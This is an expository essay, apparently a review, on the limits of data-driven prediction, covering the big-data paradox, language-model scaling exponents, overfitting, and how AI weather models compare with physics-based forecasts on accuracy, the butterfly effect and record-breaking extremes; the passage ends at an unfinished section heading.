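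Estimating ρ requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result, because the dataset contains only people who were recorded. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) used vaccination records as the benchmark. It found that a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points in May 2021. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) made a similar comparison for India. It found that a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was as accurate as a random sample of 2 people, while a designed survey about a tenth as large was as accurate as a random sample of 9.

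Succi and Coveney cite Meng for the claim that reliable inference requires access to more than 50 per cent of the data. The figure comes from an example in Meng's *A Trio of Inference Problems That Could Win You a Nobel Prize* (2014) about how much of the US population a biased dataset must cover before it is more accurate than a random sample of 400 people. The answer depends entirely on the correlation ρ. The last three rows below are Meng's, and the first applies the same formula to the value of ρ from the 2016 election.

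| Correlation ρ | Share of population needed | People, out of 320 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1% | 3.2 million |
| 0.05 | 50% | 160 million |
| 0.1 | 80% | 256 million |
| 0.5 | 99% | 317 million |

Fifty per cent is therefore the break-even point for one assumed bias and one comparison sample, and a good random sample can be enough even if it covers only a minute fraction of the population. Meng's formula also concerns population averages, whereas Succi and Coveney apply it to machine learning. Meng left predictions about individuals to a later paper.

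Bias has a different effect on a program that learns a relation between inputs and outcome. If the chance of being recorded depends only on the inputs, the relation in the records is still correct, although some input values may have few examples. A survey that reaches too few old people can still show how vaccination varies with age. But if the chance depends on the outcome, as when vaccinated people are more likely to answer at every age, the recorded relation is distorted, and more records collected the same way will not correct it.

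### Can there be too much data?

Succi and Coveney's last assertion is that too much data is as bad as none. They compare information to a population that follows the logistic equation and levels off as food runs short, and add that conflicting records may even destroy information. They describe their general rule about diminishing returns as speculation.

Returns from more data diminish, as the square-root rule implies. Succi and Coveney use the example of turbulence, where the number of variables needed to describe a flow grows as R^(9/4) and the volume it fills grows as R³. R is the Reynolds number, which measures how strongly nonlinear the flow is. A flow with ten times the Reynolds number fills 1,000 times the volume but needs only 178 times as many variables. The information per cubic metre falls but the total still rises, so the example does not support the idea that data destroy information.

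Extra data can increase the error when they are used badly. Ten readings from an unbiased thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree give an average that is off by about 0.32 degrees. Adding 90 readings from an unbiased thermometer with a typical error of 10 degrees, and weighting all 100 equally, triples the error to 0.95. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance reduces the error to 0.30, slightly less than with the good thermometer alone. A forecaster who knows how reliable each source is can always give the poor data little or no weight. The critics can still make the weaker but sound point that this knowledge has to come from something other than the size of the dataset.

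The latest version of the argument concerns language models. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls in proportion to 1/N^α as the amount of training data N grows. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) report in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that α is typically between 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.1, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. Halving the error takes four times as many samples with random sampling, and about 1.4 times as many grid points with a standard grid method for solving equations. Succi and colleagues conclude that making models ever larger is unsustainable.

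One reply is that text is partly unpredictable, so some loss would remain even with infinite data. Only the excess above this floor can shrink, and one estimate puts its exponent at about 1/3, which means that halving the excess takes about eight times the data. Succi and colleagues answer that at the sizes now in use the floor makes up most of the total loss, so the total still falls slowly. That is correct, but the rate at which total loss falls is a poor measure of how much a model has left to learn. For example, a program that learns to forecast a fair coin by counting heads and tails can never get its loss below 1 bit per toss. After 100 tosses its loss is about 1.007 bits, and the exponent for the total at that point is about 0.007, far smaller than a language model's, although the program has almost nothing left to learn.

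The theoretical argument of Succi and colleagues also has a gap. They take from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan the result that α is about 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. This is the noiseless rate n^(−s/d) from the discussion of high dimensionality, with a smoothness s of 2 and the error squared. They call 4/d a lower bound on α, but then conclude that any data with d above 40 must have an α below 0.1. This doesn't follow, because a lower bound allows α to be larger. They are still right that, in practice, once the total loss is near its floor, each further reduction takes a great deal of computing and energy.

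### More parameters than data

Critics of machine learning often cite an exchange between the physicists Freeman Dyson and Enrico Fermi. In the 1950s, Dyson showed Fermi calculations that agreed with Fermi's measurements. Fermi asked how many adjustable parameters Dyson had used, and Dyson said four. Fermi replied that his friend John von Neumann used to say he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. Fermi was right to be suspicious, because the theory behind the calculations turned out to be wrong.

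Fermi worried about overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its data and then fails on new cases. Suppose ten noisy points are scattered around a straight line. A fitted line has two parameters and averages out most of the noise. A polynomial with ten parameters can pass through all ten points, but it usually swings wildly between them. Hansen and Succi describe this problem using the ratio of data to parameters. Physicists aim to make this ratio as large as possible, and a perfect theory with no free parameters would have an infinite ratio. Modern neural networks often have a ratio below one, which should make them overfit badly.

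Experiments with neural networks contradicted this expectation. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on 50,000 small photographs whose labels they had scrambled at random. The network learned every label, so it had the capacity to memorize its data. When trained on the correct labels without any explicit safeguard against overfitting, the same network again fitted every example, but it also classified about 86 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

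With so many parameters, many settings fit the data exactly, and how well the model predicts new cases depends on which one training finds. Trevor Hastie and colleagues calculated in 2019 how this affects a linear model that uses the setting with the smallest weights when several fit equally well. Training a linear model by gradient descent from zero weights leads to the same setting. The table gives their result for independent inputs with equal variance. The noise column is in multiples of the noise variance.

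| Parameters per example | Error due to noise | Share of the true signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 90% |

The error due to noise is largest when there are about as many parameters as examples, as with the polynomial, and then falls as parameters are added. But with far more parameters than examples, the model misses most of a signal that is spread evenly over all its inputs, as the last column shows. It misses little if the signal is concentrated in a few directions in which the inputs vary strongly, so success with many parameters depends on the data having low intrinsic dimension or some similar structure.

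This is also the strongest support for Succi and Coveney's claim that more data can hurt. A model of this kind with 1,000 parameters has a noise error of 1 when trained on 500 examples, 9 when trained on 900, and 1 again when trained on 2,000. A suitable penalty on large weights removes this peak in error, so the harm comes from the fitting method.

In 2019 Succi and Coveney called overfitting "a big red light". In 2026 Hansen and Succi still call it a notorious problem, but they grant that practitioners have got round it where it was expected to cause serious trouble, and that the result often works, sometimes very well. Their complaint that the field lacks a systematic theory is fair for large networks, for which the linear calculation is only a guide. Developers detect overfitting by testing a model on cases kept out of its training. The test is informative only if they have not tuned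 the model to it, and its result applies only to conditions like those in the test set.

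## Weather forecasting as a test of the argument

Weather presents all three obstacles at once. Winds carry heat, moisture and momentum, so the equations of the atmosphere contain products of its variables and are nonlinear. A storm near Japan can alter the weather in California a few days later. Describing the air at a single moment on a standard global grid takes about 70 million numbers. Hosni and Vulpiani used weather as their main example in arguing that data cannot replace theory. In 2019, Succi and Coveney still counted it among the very hard problems. Since then, neural networks trained on records of past weather have overtaken the best physics-based models on most measures of accuracy.

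### Richardson's equations and Charney's

In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather. The atmosphere obeys known laws of motion and heat, so a forecaster could start from its measured state and step the equations for those laws forward in time. Richardson tested the method by hand on the weather over Germany on 20 May 1910. The actual surface pressure hardly changed over the six hours he calculated, but his method gave a rise of 145 hectopascals, far more than any real weather system produces.

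Hosni and Vulpiani trace the failure of Richardson's forecast to his equations, which were correct but "too accurate". They described fast waves that have no bearing on the weather, and small mismatches between his measured winds and pressures set off enormous waves of this kind in the calculation. Fast waves also lengthen the calculation by forcing it to use short time steps. A simple numerical scheme breaks down if a wave crosses more than about one grid cell per step, so waves travelling at 300 metres per second over cells 200 kilometres wide allow steps of only 11 minutes. Without those waves, the limit would depend on the winds, which are about ten times slower, so the steps could be about ten times longer.

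In the late 1940s the meteorologist Jule Charney, working with John von Neumann at Princeton, derived simplified equations that left out the fast waves. In 1950 they and Ragnar Fjørtoft used the simplest version, which had one variable at each point on the map, to make the first successful computer forecasts.

The history of weather forecasting does not support Hosni and Vulpiani's conclusion that more data improve a forecast only up to a point, after which they make it worse. Charney removed some motions from the equations but discarded no observations, and Richardson had too few observations. In the 1960s forecasters went back to equations close to Richardson's, once they had faster computers and had learned to make the starting winds and pressures consistent. Hosni and Vulpiani also concluded that a forecaster must find the right level of detail, which they call "a sort of art". This conclusion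 has held up well, and it now helps to explain the success of the method they doubted.

### A network in place of the equations

An AI weather model is a neural network N that takes the state of the whole atmosphere, x, and returns its state a short time Δt later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

The step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. For a ten-day forecast with a 24-hour step, the program runs the network ten times in succession.

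Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained a typical example. It divides the globe into one-degree cells and tracks five variables, such as temperature and wind, at 17 heights, plus nine variables at the surface, or about six million numbers per state. The network also receives the incoming sunlight and a map of land, sea and elevation. It was trained on about 58,000 states, recorded every six hours from 1979 to 2018. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the average gap between the predicted next state and the recorded one, and the network was not given any law of motion.

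The records come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by fitting a physics model to the observations. Most groups use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

Because the starting state is never known exactly, forecasters usually run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. Physics models produce these by varying the starting state and parts of the model, and many AI models do so by adding random noise inside the network. Forecasters usually score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. It is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. If two forecasts give 15 and 19 degrees and the outcome is 17, the average distance from the outcome is 2. The average distance between forecasts is also 2, counting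 each forecast's zero distance from itself, so the score is 1. Two identical forecasts of 15 degrees would score 2. A good CRPS therefore requires forecasts that are close to the outcome and no more alike than their accuracy justifies.

### How good the forecasts are in 2026

ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble has long been the standard for forecasts up to two weeks ahead. ECMWF also built an AI ensemble, which *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) found more accurate than the physics ensemble for most variables, at the surface and higher in the atmosphere.

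The leading system in late 2026 is Google's WeatherNext 3. Every hour it produces 64 forecasts, each covering 15 days. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) tested a version trained on data up to 2023 on all of 2024. For temperature near the ground, its CRPS at short range was up to 40 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's physics ensemble, measured against weather stations that the network had never seen. For the upper air, it was about 5 per cent better than its predecessor, which had already beaten the physics ensemble. That improvement is equivalent to about six more hours of forecast at the same accuracy and took little more than a year, whereas physics-based forecasting traditionally gained about a day per decade. In a live comparison over six weeks in July and August 2026, WeatherNext 3 also beat the latest version of ECMWF's AI ensemble by about 10 per cent in the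 upper air during the first week of the forecast.

The rainfall results are less clear. At short range, the network improved on earlier systems by as much as 60 per cent when measured against a satellite-based estimate of rainfall, but by only 10 per cent against rain gauges. The network had trained on the same satellite product, so the gauges are the fairer test. Rasp and colleagues also scored individual rain rates only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, which leaves out the downpours that matter most.

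*Monkey King Bang* (2026) reports that a general scientific AI model had a typical error in sea-level pressure ten days ahead of about 625 pascals, against 740 for ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, a single physics-based forecast. For temperature near the ground, the errors were 2.5 and 2.9 degrees. Such comparisons somewhat overstate the skill of AI models, because training to reduce average error encourages blurred forecasts. A sharp forecast that puts a storm 300 kilometres from its true position is wrong in two places, where it shows a storm and where it fails to. A blurred forecast that spreads a weak storm over the whole area has a smaller average error. The CRPS comparisons between ensembles are better evidence because they also reward a realistic range of outcomes.

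The advantage is smaller at longer range. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) extended the forecasts of ECMWF's AI system to six weeks. The extended system had smaller systematic errors than the physics model for most variables, but the comparison of probability scores was mixed.

### Errors that spread from small eddies to large weather systems

The formula for the forecast horizon uses a single growth rate, but errors in the atmosphere grow faster at smaller scales. Below about 400 kilometres, the difference in wind speed across an eddy of size s is roughly proportional to s^(1/3). The eddy therefore turns over in a time proportional to s/s^(1/3) = s^(2/3), and an error takes about that long to spread to eddies twice as large.

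If an error takes 10 hours to spread from eddies of 200 kilometres to eddies of 400, it takes 6.3 hours to spread from 100 kilometres to 200, and 4 hours from 50 to 100. An error that begins at 100 kilometres therefore reaches the 400-kilometre eddies after about 16 hours, and one that begins at 50 reaches them after about 20. Each further halving of the starting size adds only 0.63 times as much time as the one before, so the total never exceeds about 27 hours, however small the eddy in which the error begins, whereas the simple formula sets no upper limit.

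Some meteorologists call this finite limit the "real" butterfly effect. Larger weather patterns can be predicted further ahead, and in simulations the limit for the largest is about two weeks.

### Why forty years of data were enough

Van den Dool's estimate that a good match for the present weather would take 10³⁰ years to appear seemed to rule out forecasting from records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute much of the AI models' unexpected accuracy to the coarse-graining of their training data. The reanalyses used for training contain no individual thunderstorms or gusts, but the network still learns their average effect on the large-scale flow, because that effect is present in the recorded changes from one state to the next. Because the network has no small-scale variables, errors cannot grow quickly in them and spread to larger scales.

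Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on the two-scale version of Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones that vary about ten times more quickly. They trained networks of identical design on past states of either the slow variables alone or all 264 variables. Successive states were one, five or ten time steps apart, measured in steps of the numerical solver that generated the data.

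The coarsest network, which received the least information, made the best forecasts of the slow variables. The network that received every variable at every solver step had errors about seven times larger. Its errors grew about as fast as errors in the true system, and about eight times faster than those in the coarsest network. Because it had learned the system more faithfully, small mistakes in its fast variables quickly spoiled its forecasts of the slow ones. A solver with the exact equations and starting state makes only rounding errors, so complete detail harms its forecasts much less.

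Hassanzadeh and colleagues then examined Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model published in 2023. It has four networks, trained separately on the same reanalysis, that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The researchers ran each network by itself from 24 starting dates. They called a forecast skilful while the correlation between its departures from normal and the actual departures stayed above 0.6, a common threshold. The 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0.

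Accumulated error could also explain the Pangu-Weather result, because the 1-hour network runs 24 times for each day of forecast and each run adds its own error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the network's errors grew first at small scales and then spread to larger ones, as in a physics model, which supports their reading. But they also found that it produced more small-scale variation than the reanalysis contains, which may simply be a defect. The Lorenz experiment is stronger evidence because it also varied the amount of detail without changing the time step.

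Coarse-graining cannot explain the whole gap between 10³⁰ and 40 years, because van den Dool's estimate already concerned large-scale flow patterns, with the small eddies left out. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give other reasons, including that networks learn from similar events in other parts of the world. A rough calculation shows how much this might help. In six hours a strong wind carries air about 1,100 kilometres, and about 140 circles of that radius have the same total area as the Earth's surface. The 58,000 recorded states therefore contain about eight million regional ones. If all regions behaved alike, an analogue search could match states to within 5 per cent in about five dimensions instead of fewer than four. A region of that size almost certainly has more than five independent variables, so copying the closest past case would still fail. Most of the remaining gain must come from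 fitting a smooth function to all the cases, the possibility that Kac's lemma left open.

### Running the weather backwards

The design of these networks does not restrict them to predicting forward in time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a second network on the same reanalysis with input and output swapped, so that it predicted the previous day's weather from the current day's. This "backcast" was skilful for 6.5 days into the past, while the ordinary forecast was skilful for 9.1 days into the future.

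Backcasting with the physical equations fails almost at once, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air and running them backwards magnifies those differences. If mixing halves a ripple in temperature every hour, the reversed equations double it every hour. A ripple half as wide decays four times as fast, so in reverse it grows sixteenfold in an hour, and tiny errors soon overwhelm the calculation. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the solver for the Lorenz system backwards, it blew up in this way, as did a network trained on the complete data, but networks trained on coarse data did not.

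The successful backcast raises the question of whether AI models have learned how the atmosphere works or only how weather maps tend to change, forwards or backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject the second view as too strong, because other tests show that the models reproduce parts of atmospheric dynamics. The system the models learn is smoother than the real atmosphere and loses less information about its past. The past was still harder to predict than the future, most clearly in the tropics, where heating and friction play a larger part.

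### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig (2023) started several forecasts with an AI weather model from almost identical states. Such tiny differences grow very quickly at first in physics-based models, but in the AI model they grew slowly, with no sign of the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same in their own networks, where differences grew at the same rate whatever their initial size. Such a model has no finite limit of predictability, so reducing the starting errors always extends the forecast's useful range.

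More recent designs have not solved the problem. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested several leading models and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models errors grew quickly at first, but this growth came entirely from numerical noise.

AI models trained to produce ensembles with a realistic spread might be expected to do better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics ensemble over five days in June 2021, when strong thunderstorms hit North America. For weather patterns 4,000 kilometres across or larger, the spread of all four grew realistically. At about 400 kilometres, the three purely machine-learned models and the physics ensemble already had the maximum possible spread, so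 the test could not show whether small differences would grow. The fourth model, NeuralGCM, combines a physics solver with a network. Its spread started at less than a tenth of theirs and did not catch up.

Chen and colleagues also tracked how energy moves between scales. In the physics ensemble, small motions lost energy over the five days and the largest ones gained it. The three machine-learned models did not reproduce the loss at small scales, and two of them accumulated energy there. NeuralGCM came closest, although it had too little small-scale energy overall. These results come from a single starting date.

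The missing butterfly effect does little harm to today's forecasts. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*, a news article on the 2023 experiment, explains that measurement errors are still so large that the effect is negligible by comparison. With starting errors of realistic size, forecasts from AI models and physics models diverge at similar rates. Slow growth of tiny errors may even help, because each step of a network introduces small errors that would otherwise multiply.

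AI models that lack the butterfly effect are unreliable guides to how far ahead anyone could ever forecast the weather. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, DeepMind's 2023 weather model, to improve its forecasts for 2020. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained skilful for more than 30 days. The adjustment used the weather that followed, so nobody could make it in advance. The result shows that GraphCast can track the real weather for a month from some starting state, which is hard to reconcile with a strict two-week limit. But part of the adjustment may compensate for the model's own faults, and a model without the butterfly effect cannot show that the atmosphere lacks one.

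Climate simulations over decades are a greater concern because their results depend on how clouds and turbulence respond as conditions change, and a network trained on coarse data has learned only their average effect under past conditions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that climate networks commonly learn from data averaged over about 100 kilometres and sometimes over whole days. Such networks can closely reproduce the climate statistics of the simulations they were trained on. In idealized tests, however, data-driven models with missing variables responded wrongly to an outside influence, comparable to the effect of added greenhouse gases on the real climate. Adding the missing detail to the data might restore the physics but make ordinary forecasts less accurate.

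### Forecasts without a physics model

A defender of theory can object that these models are not purely data-driven, since a physics model helped to make the reanalysis. Suppose the physics model's earlier forecast for a place is 10 degrees, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there with a typical error of 2 degrees reads 12. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared error gives 10.4 degrees, with a typical error of about 0.9. The same procedure spreads information to places without instruments. Outside the tropics, wind speed depends closely on how steeply pressure changes from place to place, so pressure readings over an ocean also correct the estimated winds. As *Learning from nature* (2025) explains, networks that train on reanalysis learn these physical relationships implicitly.

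Most AI models also rely on physics every day, because their starting state comes from the same procedure. WeatherNext 3 takes in recent satellite images directly but still starts from ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere.

The objection is correct, but it does not explain why the networks beat the physics models they depend on. If the networks had only copied ECMWF's model, they would have inherited its errors. Observations correct the reanalysis several times a day, so the sequence of states also contains information about how the real atmosphere differs from the model, and a network can learn from that.

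Several groups have now built forecasting systems that use no physics model. *GraphDOP* (2024) introduced an ECMWF system that trains on satellite and conventional observations, with no reanalysis as input or target. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version with ECMWF's physics model for June 2022, checking both against weather instruments. In the northern middle latitudes, the two were about equally accurate in the upper air for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics model was better. Near the ground, GraphDOP started with a temperature error of 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the physics model, and stayed ahead until the fourth day. Its surface winds were more accurate for all ten days. The comparison covers one summer month, and the physics model was on a coarser grid than ECMWF normally uses, which puts it at a disadvantage near mountains and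 coasts.

*OCELOT* (2026) describes a similar global system from the US weather agency NOAA. The system was trained on observations from 2015 to 2023, and in tests on 2025 it was less accurate than the agency's operational physics model. At longer range, it was clearly more accurate than assuming that temperatures and winds near the ground would not change.

The best results so far are for regional forecasts up to 18 hours ahead. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's ObsCast, which was built in two stages. One network learned to turn satellite, radar and station readings into a detailed map of current conditions, with station measurements as the targets. A second network, trained on the first one's maps of past years, forecasts from six hours of raw observations. Over the United States, ObsCast's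 forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind near the ground were more accurate than those of three operational physics models in almost every comparison, including at stations left out of training. The main exception was temperature more than 14 hours ahead, where the American high-resolution model was slightly better. ObsCast's advantage in rainfall lasted four to eight hours.

ObsCast is a regional system with no continuous information about the weather arriving from Canada, so at longer lead times its errors along the northern border of the United States were much larger than the American model's. This is a practical form of non-locality that a global system avoids.

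These systems meet the definition of purely data-driven prediction, and they forecast real weather usefully. That contradicts Hosni and Vulpiani's claim that, without a theory, a forecaster can rely only on analogues. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that global systems built on observations alone still lag well behind operational physics models. GraphDOP's upper-air results suggest that this is because instruments are sparse in the upper air, where a physics model fills the gaps between them.

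*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that forecasts made only from observations would be vulnerable to interruptions and changes in the observing network. AI models that start from physics-based estimates already have a milder version of this problem. In an August 2026 memorandum, ECMWF described tests in which it withheld one kind of observation at a time. Its AI model usually lost more accuracy than its physics model, and in the tropics it sometimes lost twice as much. Some of the largest differences came from withholding conventional measurements, perhaps because the remaining data then looked less like the training data. The AI model's extra loss was still smaller than its overall lead over the physics model.

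## Predicting events beyond the record

The critics' firmest claim is that a program trained on data can interpolate between known cases but cannot extrapolate beyond them. Record-breaking weather is a natural test of this claim because a physics model solves the same equations on the hottest day in history as on any other day, whereas a neural network learns from only a few decades of past weather.

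### What counts as extrapolation

With one variable, it is easy to see whether a new case lies outside the range of the data. With several variables, the usual test is whether the case lies outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every recorded case. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting a case inside the hull counts as interpolation, and predicting one outside it counts as extrapolation.

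If extrapolation means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data, machine learning extrapolates nearly all the time, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). In a ball of 100 dimensions, more than 99 per cent of the volume lies within 5 per cent of the surface, so new points tend to fall outside the hull of the old ones. If the points fill the ball evenly, enclosing a new one takes about 2^(d/2)/d examples in d dimensions, or 11 trillion when d is 100. Balestriero and colleagues also represented each of a million photographs by 30 numbers taken from a trained network, and only about 1 per cent of new photographs fell inside the hull. Networks still classify new photographs well, so whether a point lies outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will predict it.

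A new state can lie outside the convex hull of the recorded states even when a system has low intrinsic dimension. In Volterra's model, the stocks of prey and predators follow a closed, rounded curve, which has only one dimension. Any new point on this curve lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier points, even if an almost identical state is already on record.

A stricter definition counts a case as extrapolation only if at least one variable lies beyond its own recorded range. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in a large test of weather models. But it sets a separate record for each grid cell and calendar month, and such local records are often broken. It counted 162,751 cases of record heat in 2020, an average of about 220 of the 244,450 land cells at each time checked. By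 this definition, the state of the whole atmosphere was therefore probably out of range almost all year. Many of these cases would also be familiar elsewhere, since 38°C may be a record in Manchester but is ordinary in summer in Seville. A geometric test alone therefore cannot show whether a network that applies much the same rule everywhere has been trained on similar conditions.

### Cyclones left out of training

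A more direct test is to withhold the strongest events from a model's training data and see whether it can forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They judged a storm's strength by its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. From the reanalysis for 1979 to 2015, they removed every state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. The removed states made up a quarter of the data and were roughly those with a cyclone of Category 3 or above.

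A control version left out the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones. One version left out only the strong storms of the western Pacific, another left out only those of the North Atlantic, and one kept everything. Sun and colleagues trained each of the five versions five times, then tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

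The versions trained on strong cyclones predicted them fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. In the version trained without them, the pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Its average scores for global weather matched those of the other versions, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the fault.

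The reduced data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Unlike tropical cyclones, which get their energy from condensing moisture, these storms get it from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their wind and pressure are related differently. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The version without western Pacific storms still forecast strong intensification in the western Pacific, and for 3 of the 13 test storms it did about as well as the version with all the data.

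Adding physical constraints might not have prevented the failure. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the wind around a cyclone approximately balances the pull of its low pressure. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from both the full version and the version without strong storms broke this balance, so the imbalance cannot explain why only the full version succeeded.

This result is the best evidence for the critics' claim because the control rules out a mere shortage of data as the explanation. The study tested one early model on one kind of storm, but Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to fail too, because they learn in much the same way.

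### The Dubai storm

Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In the reanalysis, which averages over larger areas, 60 millimetres fell around the city in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33 since 1979. GraphCast nevertheless forecast 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 eight days ahead.

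Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, asked how the model predicted the Dubai storm. It might have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai or learned from equally strong storms of the same type in other regions, a process they call translocation. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north, the wettest of which brought 126 millimetres of rain in 12 hours.

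To decide between the two explanations, they continued GraphCast's training on altered data in which storms of this type outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 millimetres of rain, leaving the records for Dubai unchanged. The retrained model still forecast the right winds and pressures, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres. This shows that what GraphCast learns about rain elsewhere affects its forecasts for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered data falsely showed the most powerful storms of this type bringing no more than 30 millimetres, rather than simply omitting heavy rain.

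GraphCast also underestimated rainfall that was well within the range of its training data. Sun and colleagues selected five of the wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with about 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast peaks of only 30 to 60 millimetres. FuXi, another AI model, forecast about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead. Both forecasts relied on the same training data, so the rarity of the storm cannot explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the blurring encouraged by training to reduce average error.

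### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested extrapolation on a much larger scale. They used the reanalysis for 1979 to 2017 to find the records for each land cell and month, then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one. For 2020 they added 32,991 cases of record cold and 53,345 of record wind to the cases of record heat. They then compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics model.

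The AI models were generally more accurate than HRES over all cases, but HRES was more accurate than all three for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the old record. HRES had a roughly constant error for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

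Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a KIT press release (2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

### Scoring only the extreme days

Choosing which forecasts to score based on the outcome distorts the comparison. Suppose that, given everything anyone can know in advance, tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 41 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree. The best single forecast is 41, and it is right on average over many such days. The table shows how this forecast appears to someone who scores only the hotter days.

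| Days scored | Share of days | Average temperature | Apparent error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 41.0 | 0 |
| Above 42 | 16% | 42.5 | −1.5 |
| Above 43 | 2.3% | 43.4 | −2.4 |
| Above 44 | 0.13% | 44.3 | −3.3 |

A perfect forecast of the mean looks 1.5 degrees too cold when scored only on days above 42 degrees, and the apparent error grows as the threshold rises. Scoring only those days also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who always predicts 43 has a typical error of 0.65 degrees on them, compared with 1.6 for the forecaster who predicts the mean, but over all days the typical errors are 2.2 and 1.0. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

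The physics model's smaller bias needs a further explanation, because a random draw from the same bell curve would also average 41 on those days. Suppose a place has a mean temperature of 35 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, and a physics model's forecasts have a random error, typically 1.5 degrees either way. When the model forecasts 43, the true value is probably lower, because days of 42 are much more common there than days of 44. The best estimate is 35 + 0.8 × (43 − 35), or 41.4. A network trained to reduce its average squared error learns to shrink its forecasts towards the mean in the same way.

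Over all days, the shrunken forecast has a typical error of 1.3 degrees, compared with 1.5 for the physics model. On days that actually reach 43 degrees, the shrunken forecast averages 41.4 and its typical error is 2.0, while the physics model is right on average and its error is still 1.5. Each further degree of heat adds 0.2 degrees to the shrunken forecast's bias. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern, but these two forecasts contain the same information, since each can be calculated from the other. A bias that grows with the size of the record is therefore not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate.

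Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, removed this difference by recalibrating every model in the same way. They used each model's 2020 forecasts and the actual outcomes to turn each single-value forecast into a probability distribution, requiring only that a higher forecast not imply lower temperatures. The two forecasts in the example would then receive identical scores. The researchers scored only the part of each distribution beyond an extreme threshold, but they did so for every day, so that false alarms counted too.

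After recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed when the thresholds were historical records. The method measures how much a user could learn from a forecast if they knew how to correct it. Biegert and colleagues fitted the corrections to the same year they scored, so a forecaster could not have achieved these results in advance.

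### Ensembles on record-breaking days

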